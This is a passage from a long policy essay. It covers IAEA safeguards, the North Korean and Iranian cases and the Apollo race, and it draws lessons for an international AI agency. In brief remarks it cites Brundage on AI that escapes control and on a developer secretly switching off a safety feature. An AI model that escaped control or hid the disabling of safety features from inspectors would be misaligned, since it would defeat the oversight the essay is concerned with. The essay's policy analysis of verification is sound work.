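For its first few years, the agency mostly gave technical help. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of Röhrlich's book, notes that the agency hired its first inspector two years after its founding and did not carry out an inspection until 1962. Developing countries suspected that the great powers wanted to deny them the benefits of nuclear technology, and industrial countries worried that inspectors would steal commercial secrets.

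Inspection became central to the agency's work through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The United States and the Soviet Union led the negotiations, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting, inspection and monitoring. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls on members to share it. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but they do not have to open their own programmes to inspection.

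The five nuclear-weapon states have since volunteered some of their civilian sites for inspection. Each gives the agency a list of eligible facilities, and the agency chooses which to check. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept inspection only of particular items. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* includes all of these arrangements in its total of 190 states.

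| Type of state | What the agency may check |
|---|---|
| NPT member without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material in peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it |
| The five nuclear-weapon states | Facilities the agency picks from a list the state provides |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | Only the items named in each agreement |

Even a state in the top row may withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as fuelling a submarine reactor, after making an arrangement with the agency.

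The treaty also reversed earlier positions, because the United States and the Soviet Union now accepted inspection as adequate for other countries. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had rejected inspection alone as inadequate. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a system of reports and inspections quite similar to the one in the NPT, and the United States and its allies rejected that too. According to Fischer, the main difference is that the Soviet scheme would also have covered the two superpowers.

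There are several explanations for why so many states accepted this unequal arrangement. Röhrlich argues that the agency offered them tangible benefits, and that technical help kept them in a system they might otherwise have left. In a review of the book, the historian Akira Kurosaki replies that it does not show whether the agency would have lost its importance if it had restricted access to the technology. Fischer gives more weight to security. Many countries that could have built a bomb were protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, and for some, having a bomb would have been more dangerous than not having one. A state may also give up nuclear weapons because it wants its neighbours to do the same, and inspections help it trust them to do so.

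The benefits of civilian nuclear technology probably mattered most in getting countries to join the agency in the 1950s, when many expected atomic energy to make them rich. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". But security seems to better explain why countries with advanced nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, accepted inspection of their entire nuclear programs. Sharing the technology also carried a risk. India used civilian help from Canada and the United States to make the nuclear device it tested in 1974.

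### Declaring and counting the material

Inspections begin with a declaration in which a state that has joined the NPT without nuclear weapons tells the agency what nuclear material it holds and where. The state also supplies the designs of its plants so that inspectors can work out where material might be removed unnoticed. Full accounting starts once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, whereas the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have started with the mines.

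Diversion means removing declared nuclear material for a forbidden purpose. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary extends the term to material removed "for purposes unknown". So if material is missing and the government cannot explain where it went, that is a problem even if inspectors have not found a bomb or proved what the government intended.

To find out whether any is missing, the operator of each plant keeps accounts much as a shop does, and inspectors check them. At the end of each period they calculate:

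**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Anything the plant produces counts as a receipt, and known losses count as shipments. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends the year with 590 kg, its accounts are 10 kg short (500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 590).

Whether 10 kg matters depends on how much a bomb needs. The agency's threshold, called a significant quantity, is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, which needs further enrichment before it is useful in a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. The Soviet Union's entire pledge to Eisenhower's bank, 50 kg in low-enriched form, would fall short of the 75 kg threshold.

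The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", allowing for waste during manufacture. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that this is not the minimum a bomb requires, although people often describe it that way. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about who might be building the bomb.

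The missing 10 kg in the example is therefore more than a significant quantity, but it might only reflect measurement error. Plutonium in a large plant is often dissolved in acid or stuck to the inside of pipes, and no instrument measures it perfectly. If measurements of the 8,000 kg passing through the plant could be wrong by 1%, the accounts could be out by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nothing had been stolen. A thief could also take that much while the accounts still appeared to balance.

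Closing the accounts more often helps, though how much depends on the type of error. If a scale always reads 1% too high, the monthly errors still add up to the same 80 kg over the year, whereas random monthly errors partly cancel out. The table ignores errors in measuring the opening and closing stock.

| Error in measuring 8,000 kg a year | Uncertainty over the year | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
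| 1%, always in the same direction | 80 kg | 10 |
| 1% each month, random | about 23 kg | about 3 |
| 0.1%, always in the same direction | 8 kg | 1 |

For a plant this size, accounting alone could rule out the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium only if the measurements were about ten times more accurate than in the example. The problem is much smaller at an ordinary power station, where the material is sealed inside fuel assemblies that inspectors can count.

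### Seals, cameras and visits

Inspectors cannot remeasure all the nuclear material on each visit, so they also look for signs that someone has moved it. They close containers with numbered seals that cannot be opened and replaced without leaving traces, and they install cameras over places such as the pools where power stations keep used fuel. If a seal is intact and the recordings show no unexplained movement, the inspectors can rely on the previous measurement. If a seal is broken or a camera fails, they have to measure the material again, although neither event proves that any was diverted.

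During a visit, inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. The Statute gives them access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to check the material under safeguards, though the state may send officials to accompany them. In practice, the agency concentrated for decades on sites that states had declared.

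The agency aims to inspect often enough that nobody could remove a significant quantity undetected between visits. According to Moore, cutting the significant quantity for plutonium from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspecting about twice as often. He thinks the expense is one reason the threshold is politically sensitive, since the agency is chronically short of money.

The IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* puts the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, with no increase for inflation, and total resources at €759 million. About 39% of the regular budget, or €172.4 million, goes to safeguards, according to the IAEA's *Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget for 2026*. That averages around €900,000 for each of 190 states. In a statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU expressed concern that members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of that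 year's dues.

### Looking for what a state has not declared

Inspectors cannot detect a secret plant by accounting for nuclear material at declared ones. The agency learned how serious this gap was in the early 1990s, when it discovered that some states had undeclared nuclear material and activities. Inspectors had mainly been checking whether states' declarations were correct, and now they also had to judge whether the declarations were complete.

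In 1993 the agency began a programme to close the gap, and in 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign alongside its existing agreement. A state that signs must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, some kinds of waste and the manufacture of equipment such as enrichment centrifuges. Inspectors may visit more places, sometimes at a few hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium.

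The traces that nuclear material leaves behind are one of the IAEA's biggest advantages. A plant operator who removes every container before inspectors arrive may still leave enough dust to show what happened there. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, point out that bomb materials give off measurable signatures and that inspectors can find tiny amounts, whereas AI is mostly software.

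With both agreements in force, the agency can try to reach what it calls a broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in a country has remained in peaceful use. It first reached this conclusion for a state in 1999. The protocol is voluntary, so a government planning a secret programme can decline to sign it. The agency also accepts that it can never give absolute assurance. It hopes the risk of early detection will deter governments from cheating, but it cannot measure how many it has deterred.

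### From the Board of Governors to the Security Council

An inspector who finds a breach reports it to the agency's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board agrees that the state has broken its agreement, it tells the state to remedy the breach, as it again told Iran to do (IAEA, 2026). The Board must also report the breach to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council.

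The agency's own penalties are mild. The Board can cut off technical help to a state and ask it to return material and equipment it received through the agency. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can suspend a persistent offender by a two-thirds majority if the Board recommends it. These measures do little against a government that needs nothing from the agency or has already built its own plants.

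Anything stronger, such as binding economic sanctions or military action, is up to the Security Council. The Soviet Union had proposed the Statute's link to the Council, which preserved the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove. The five countries with a veto are also the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Each can use its veto to block punishment of itself or a friendly government, however strong the inspectors' evidence.

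## What happened when states broke nuclear rules

The IAEA reports breaches and the Security Council decides on serious penalties, so detection and enforcement can fail separately. Both went very differently in Iraq, South Africa, North Korea and Iran.

### Iraq and the limits of declared sites

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and by the 1980s inspectors were visiting its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared and found it all there. Meanwhile Iraqi scientists were secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. The secret programme had grown after Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981.

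The IAEA discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, which its inspectors had missed for almost a decade, only because Iraq lost the war over Kuwait in 1991. After an American-led coalition drove out Iraqi forces, the Security Council made Iraq accept far wider searches as a condition of the ceasefire. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away calutrons, large magnetic machines for separating uranium, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September, another team found documents on weapon design, and Iraqi officials held its members in a car park for four days when they refused to give the papers back.

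After this failure, the Board of Governors confirmed in 1992 that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites. It also asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The failure also led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

In March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of renewed inspections in Iraq had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies still invaded less than two weeks later, and their own search teams found no such programme either.

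### South Africa and a willing government

South Africa broke no treaty by building its six nuclear bombs, because it dismantled them before joining the NPT in July 1991. In 1977, a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a test in the Kalahari desert. Soviet and Western pressure led South Africa to call off the test, but it went on to build the bombs.

South African President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons in March 1993. By then, inspectors had spent more than a year checking the country's uranium. To make sure no bomb remained, they compared the enrichment plant's old operating records with the uranium still in stock. They also examined leftover weapon parts and watched as the test shafts were made unusable. They concluded that the government's account was consistent with the evidence.

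The inspections in South Africa were slow even though the government wanted to help, and old production records are never exact. South Africa disarmed because Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, apartheid was ending, and the government wanted to escape its isolation. The inspections did not cause that decision, but they gave other countries a reason to believe that South Africa had disarmed.

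### North Korea and a breach that went unpunished

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but put off inspections until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used fuel on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory and analysed the dust.

Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated. About 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year and about 13% after three. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, so North Korea's declaration was false and it might have been hiding more plutonium.

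The agency had caught the false declaration within months of its first inspection. It asked to visit two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT, as any member may do on three months' notice. The board reported the case to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to comply. China opposed sanctions, and the council imposed none.

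North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and in 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze on its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors watched the frozen plants for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after that test, more than 13 years after the board's first report.

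### Iran, inspected and bombed

In 2002 an exile group exposed a secret Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and this time the permanent members agreed to act. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted extensive inspections and limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, although the agency was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019.

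The inspectors could measure much of what followed. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). About 265 kg of that would be uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's 25 kg threshold. This fits current director general Rafael Grossi's warning that the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs.

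On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because Iran had not helped explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, as Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts. The United States joined the attack nine days later. During the bombing, Grossi said the IAEA had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb.

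The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The bombing therefore set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also left the IAEA without knowledge of the stockpile. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) quotes four Western governments on this loss. The agency's reports do not show whether the bombing made an Iranian bomb less likely.

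### Inspectors' access since the bombing

The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the sites the bombing had missed. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In early June they carried out one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power station (IAEA, 2026). The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) noted in September that no inspections took place in the following reporting period. Inspectors later returned to Bushehr, but to no other site that quarter. In November the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was, or whether it held nuclear material.

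Iran blames the attacks for inspectors' lack of access. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2026), argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that war had made safe access "materially impossible", and that treaty law excuses a state from obligations it cannot perform. He also said the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material. The first argument was strong during the bombing, since the agency itself had pulled out. It is weaker now that inspectors say they are ready to return and no technical obstacle remains. The second does not clear Iran, because its safeguards agreement allows the board to report the country when the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted.

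Iran could in principle send the IAEA an updated list of its uranium without admitting inspectors. But such a list could help Israel and the United States choose targets, and Moscow had the same fear about disclosing its mines and laboratories in 1946. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September that his country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

Iran was still a member of the NPT in November 2026. In September a member of parliament submitted an urgent proposal to leave. According to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), a colleague on the national security committee replied that Iran would stay, on instructions from senior officials, and that it should leave only if it already had a nuclear weapon. But in mid-November the state broadcaster carried another senior member's claim that Iranians seriously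 wanted to withdraw (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)).

### How the veto shaped the response

The 2015 deal with Iran included a way around the Security Council veto, known as snapback. If a party complained that Iran was not keeping its commitments, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Vetoing that vote would therefore bring the sanctions back. France, Germany and Britain triggered the mechanism in August 2025, and the United Nations secretariat treats the sanctions as back in force since 27 September.

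Although snapback could restore the sanctions on paper, it could not make Russia and China help enforce them. Both deny that it took effect. In September 2026 they vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the UN experts who monitor the sanctions, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*).

Eight days before that veto, the IAEA's board had voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote came 15 months after the finding of non-compliance. Russia, China and Niger voted against, eight states abstained, and one could not vote because it had not paid its dues. The Council discussed the case on 27 October over Russian and Chinese objections, but their vetoes make new sanctions unlikely.

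Across these cases, punishment has had little to do with how good the inspectors' evidence was.

| Case | What inspectors reported | What other states did |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | A false declaration, with laboratory evidence | No sanctions, then a negotiated freeze |
| Iraq, 2003 | No sign of a revived nuclear programme | Invaded |
| Iran, 2006 | Failure to cooperate over undeclared work | UN sanctions, then a deal |
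| Iran, 2025 | A large stockpile and poor cooperation, but no proof of a weapon | Two states bombed it |

Whether a state was attacked over its nuclear program depended largely on how well it could retaliate. In 1994 the Pentagon considered bombing North Korea's reactor, but an attack could have started a war in which North Korean artillery shelled Seoul. Iraq, which was invaded in 2003, and Iran, which was bombed in 2025, were less able to retaliate. A treaty on frontier AI would have to bind the United States and China, which are even harder to punish than North Korea was.

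### What the breaches imply for an AI agency

In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024), Akash Wasil uses such cases to show the limits of copying the IAEA. He also cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which can order an inspection at 12 hours' notice. In 2021 its members suspended some of Syria's privileges for breaking the chemical weapons treaty, but Russia backed Syria in the Security Council, where it could veto stronger measures. Wasil concludes that inspectors provide valuable information but cannot replace the great powers' willingness to act.

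Wasil expects states to comply with agreements only some of the time, and thinks an AI agreement should buy time for safety research instead of trying to stop advanced AI forever. By that standard, the North Korean freeze looks more successful than its ending suggests, because it halted plutonium production at the known plants for eight years. An eight-year pause in AI development would be very valuable if researchers used the time well and nobody continued in secret.

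Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, is more favourable to the idea in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. He thinks such a body would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts. It could then check that every major developer met basic standards on risks that almost everyone wants to avoid, such as AI that escapes control. He expects chips to be easier to track than nuclear technology because so few companies can make them.

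Brundage argues that the IAEA had access and credibility in Iran, but Iran was bombed anyway. The agency could measure uranium much more easily than it could establish whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon, a question on which Israel and the United States apparently disagreed. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem. AI inspectors might similarly track the ten largest data centres but miss a company that had switched off an important safety feature to speed up its automated research.

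Governments may also have less time to respond to a breach of AI rules. The 2015 deal tried to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react. Brundage thinks some dangerous steps in AI might take only hours, though he stresses that nobody knows. Even if a breach took a few months, a referral like Iran's, which took 15 months, would come too late.

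Brundage's conclusion that an agency may be necessary but would not be sufficient seems right, and the events of 2026 are further evidence that it would not be sufficient. They also suggest that an agency has difficulty staying credible once its reports have serious consequences. Najafi now accuses the IAEA of "politically influenced reporting", and Russia and China joined Iran in condemning the referral as political.

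These cases are less discouraging for a deal between two equals. North Korea and Iran were weaker states under rules that the nuclear powers did not have to follow, so others had to punish them. The United States and China could enforce a deal by threatening to resume racing, as in the repeated game that Abraham and colleagues modelled, and would not need the Security Council to act.

### Why so few states have the bomb

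The best argument for the nuclear system is the number of states that never built a weapon. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine states have them. North Korea is the only state that joined the NPT and later built a bomb.

Kennedy's number is a poor measure of what the agency prevented, because many countries that could build a bomb already had an ally's protection, and the United States used its leverage to stop secret work in South Korea and Taiwan. The agency also has a mixed record of finding hidden programmes by itself. It missed Iraq's, and it learned of Libya's and Syria's only after foreign governments had uncovered them.

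The treaty seems to deserve some of the credit. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after allowing for the fact that states without nuclear ambitions are more likely to join. The study could not separate the effect of inspections from that of the promise not to build weapons, but inspections probably helped by making cheating slower and more expensive. Iraq had to build a second, hidden programme because inspectors were watching its declared fuel, and it still had no bomb after nearly ten years.

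An AI agency with a record like the IAEA's might keep many states from acquiring dangerous systems, but there is much less reason to think it would restrain the leading states. The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT took effect in 1970 and about 70,000 by 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet.

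## Apollo and Kennedy's offer to go to the Moon with the Soviet Union

Apollo was a contest for prestige, unlike the nuclear cases, in which governments were trying to limit a weapon. Partway through, the United States offered to make it a joint project with the Soviet Union, then went on to win.

### Why Kennedy chose the Moon

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957 and put the first person, Yuri Gagarin, into space on 12 April 1961. NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon* describes the pressure on President Kennedy to "catch up to and overtake" the Soviets. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, Kennedy asked that April whether the United States could beat the Soviets to the Moon, and he asked for a programme with "dramatic results in which we could win". A Moon landing required a much larger rocket than either country had,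 so the Soviet lead in smaller rockets would matter less. On 25 May, Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade.

Kennedy gave the programme a larger purpose in a speech at Rice University in Houston on 12 September 1962, reprinted as *The Space Challenge* (1962). He said the United States could "help decide" whether space would be "a sea of peace or a new terrifying theater of war" only from a position of pre-eminence. This is an early, modest form of the claim that the leader sets the rules, since helping to decide means only having a say. He went further elsewhere in the speech, saying that America had vowed to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space and could keep that vow only if it was first. But the two superpowers agreed to ban such weapons from orbit in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, two years before anyone landed on the Moon.

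### What Apollo cost

Casey Dreier of The Planetary Society calculated from NASA budget documents that the United States spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts the peak at roughly $42 billion a year, adjusted for inflation. NASA received about 4% of federal spending from 1964 to 1966, and more than half of that went to Apollo, according to *Budget of NASA* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

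NASA's staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966. The number of people contractors employed on the programme rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*.

Spending on AI is now much larger than spending on Apollo was. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the planned capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at up to $828 billion in 2026. That is about 20 times what Apollo cost in its most expensive year and more than two and a half times the cost of the whole programme, though some of the money will go on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets. The American economy has also grown much larger since the 1960s. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) estimates that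 Apollo took about 0.4% of national output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. The five companies plan to spend about eight times that.

### The offer of a joint expedition

Kennedy had considered going to the Moon with the Soviets almost from the start. He twice suggested cooperation to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, when they met in Vienna in June 1961, according to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*. A year later the two countries agreed to share weather-satellite data, map the Earth's magnetic field and experiment with communications satellites. In *International Cooperation during the Space Race*, Cross (2022) found from American archives that Khrushchev was also open to exploring space together, but wanted progress on disarmament first.

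Relations between the superpowers had improved by the summer of 1963. They had come close to war over Cuba the previous October, but in August they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. There were also signs that the Soviet Union might not be trying to reach the Moon. The British astronomer Bernard Lovell visited Soviet observatories and reported that the Academy of Sciences seemed to have postponed a crewed landing. The academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh, had told him that nobody could yet protect cosmonauts from intense solar outbursts, and that robots could do the science faster and more cheaply. According to *The Partnership*, a NASA history reproduced by Apollo Explorer, some Americans concluded that the Soviets had dropped out of the race. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, suspected a ploy to put the American programme under international scrutiny.

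When reporters asked Kennedy in July whether he would continue the Moon program without a Soviet rival, he said yes. He said a Moon flight would demonstrate "the capacity to dominate space", which he thought essential to a leading power. On 18 September his adviser McGeorge Bundy told him he could either press for cooperation or keep using the Soviet effort to spur the American one. "If we cooperate, the pressure comes off," Bundy wrote.

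Two days later, Kennedy asked the UN General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition". He proposed that the two countries explore a joint expedition, with astronauts representing all nations, according to the National Security Archive's *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space* (2021). Arthur Schlesinger, who was drafting the speech, included the idea because he wanted a dramatic gesture towards Moscow. He had forgotten that Kennedy had already raised the subject in Vienna.

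Kennedy insisted that the proposal was consistent with the Rice speech, though the two seem to conflict. He told a congressman that America's effort in space allowed it to offer cooperation "with no suspicion anywhere that we speak from weakness". On this view, a country must first compete before it can stop competing on good terms. But that effort may draw the rival into the race.

### Moscow's answer and the reaction in Congress

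The reporter Merriman Smith wrote that day, in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (1963), that Andrei Gromyko, who had rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946 and was now foreign minister, called Kennedy's speech "very good". The Soviet government then made no official comment, and the Soviet press almost ignored the offer. On 26 October, Khrushchev said his country had no intention of joining a race to the Moon, and the State Department believed him. But by early November he was denying that the Soviet Union had given up on a landing.

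Cross writes that Khrushchev accepted the joint expedition in principle. But an American intelligence memo quoted in the same chapter suggests that he found the offer vague enough to express general approval without committing to negotiations.

Many American engineers were sceptical as well. Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's centre for crewed flight, said "I tremble at the thought of the integration problems", since connecting rockets and spacecraft was hard enough when American firms had made both. Alton Frye, an analyst at RAND, thought that combining the two countries' hardware would delay a landing well into the 1970s and cost more. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, proposed a simpler division of labour, in which the Americans would land and the Soviets would provide uncrewed and logistical support.

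Congress had spent billions on beating the Soviets and had no warning of the offer. Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on crewed spaceflight, told his staff, "I'd just as soon attempt to cooperate with any rattlesnake in Texas". Another subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget to $4.2 billion from the $5.7 billion Kennedy had requested. Bundy had been right that cooperation would relieve the pressure, but that pressure was also why Congress funded the programme.

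Kennedy continued anyway. On 12 November he ordered NASA's administrator, James Webb, to plan substantive cooperation with the Soviet Union, including on lunar landings, and to report by 15 December. The CIA's *Cooperation with the USSR on Outer Space Matters* (1963) contains the order. Kennedy was assassinated ten days after signing it.

Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, renewed the offer at the UN in December. That same month, Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint crewed landing without congressional consent, and repeated the ban in later budgets. In a report to Johnson in early 1964, held by the National Security Archive, NASA warned that space technology was partly interchangeable with military technology. By that spring, Webb thought the Soviets were not ready for anything more ambitious than the existing exchanges of data.

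Khrushchev's son Sergei said that his father changed his mind in early November 1963 and decided to accept Kennedy's offer (Sietzen 1997, *Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer*). This is one relative's account, given 34 years afterwards, and according to The Space Review, he is still historians' main source on the Soviet response. After Kennedy's death, the Soviet leadership stopped seriously considering the idea, partly because Khrushchev had no personal relationship with Johnson. The Soviet missile forces were also strongly opposed. Even if Khrushchev had accepted while Kennedy was alive, both leaders would have had to overcome powerful opponents at home.

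### When the Soviet Union entered the race

The Soviet government did not approve a programme to land people on the Moon until 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy announced his goal. During that time, the United States was racing a rival that had no such programme.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | Commits to a landing | Leads in crewed flight, but has no landing programme |
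| September 1963 | Offers a joint expedition | Engineers are studying a landing without government approval |
| August 1964 | Is three years into Apollo | Commits to a landing |
| July 1969 | Lands two astronauts | Has lost two of its new Moon rockets in test launches |

The Soviets were competing in other ways. They kept achieving firsts in orbit, and in the spring of 1963 they began building a huge facility for a giant new rocket, though without a clear plan for using it. For years they did not think the Americans were serious about the Moon. Then, in May or June 1964, the chief Soviet rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, made a landing his top priority and persuaded Khrushchev to pay for it. The historian Asif Siddiqi told The Space Review that the reasons are unclear, but one of Korolev's engineers thought the trigger might have been an American test flight in May that carried a model of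 the Apollo capsule. If so, Apollo helped prompt the Soviet push for a Moon landing that Americans had assumed was already under way.

A secret American planning paper quoted by Cross acknowledged that, as far as anyone knew, the Soviet Union had not committed itself to a race for a Moon landing, though most people believed there was one, so American officials had not simply been misled. Kennedy had also said that he would continue even without a rival. Whether China is racing to build superintelligence is disputed, but good evidence that it is not might do little to slow the United States, whose government also wants AI dominance for other reasons.

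### Apollo-Soyuz

After the landing of July 1969, American astronauts landed on the Moon five more times, the last in 1972. Cooperation with the Soviets grew as the competition became less intense. Specialists from both countries began meeting to exchange medical data from their flights. At one meeting, Soviet participants were very interested in the pressurised suits that Apollo astronauts had worn on the Moon, and mentioned a request to buy several. Three cosmonauts had died without such suits while returning to Earth in 1971, and according to a CIA bulletin, suits might have saved them.

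On 15 July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft and a Soviet Soyuz took off separately and docked in orbit two days later. The mission avoided most of the problems that had worried Gilruth, since each country kept its own rocket and spacecraft and the engineers had to join the two spacecraft at only one point. In 1963 George Mueller, another NASA manager, had compared future cooperation to Antarctica, where American and Soviet scientists worked in the same region but "got there in different ships", and Apollo-Soyuz followed much the same pattern.

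The Apollo-Soyuz flight showed that two hostile states could trust each other with their crews' lives. According to the National Security Archive, cooperation in space continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. But NASA doubted the value of a second flight of the same kind, the Soviets ruled out a flight using their Salyut space station, and American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until 1995. Because the race to the Moon had ended six years before Apollo-Soyuz, the flight is poor evidence that a joint project can prevent a race.

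### What people take from Apollo for AI

The White House invokes the space race to call for winning the AI race. Apollo is evidence that an American government can set a hard technical goal and reach it first, but it is much weaker evidence that reaching the goal brings control over other states, since the landing gave the United States no authority over the Moon.

Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, use Apollo as a model for organising AI development. They were responding to a congressional advisory commission that in November 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Chessen and Martell argue that a secret, military project would lose the public's trust and could set off a militarised race with China. They prefer an open, civilian programme to fund safety research, education, energy and practical uses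 such as health care. They also reject the idea that AGI would be a "wonder weapon", and think the country that applies AI most widely will benefit most.

Chessen and Martell's programme would probably be safer than a secret one, because outsiders could see more of it and it would fund research that companies neglect. It is less clear that it would reassure Beijing, because Chinese officials would read that Chessen and Martell want both to present AGI as a peaceful scientific endeavour and to help the Trump administration enhance America's "global AI dominance". Apollo was also public and civilian, and the Soviet Union still responded with its own landing programme.

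Others cite the space race as a warning. Scott argues that presenting AI as a contest with winners and losers makes each country more afraid of being left behind. He also argues that the effects of the space race were largely confined to telecommunications and aerospace, whereas AI will affect every part of the economy. In a shorter version of the essay, *Collaboration, not competition, should shape AI governance* (2025), he offers the internet and GPS as better models. GPS is an odd choice, since the American military built and still operates it. But the warning about fear fits what happened in 1963, when members of Congress treated Kennedy's offer to cooperate as a retreat. Talk of a race can similarly make any safety rule look like a concession to the other side.

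### Where the comparison breaks down

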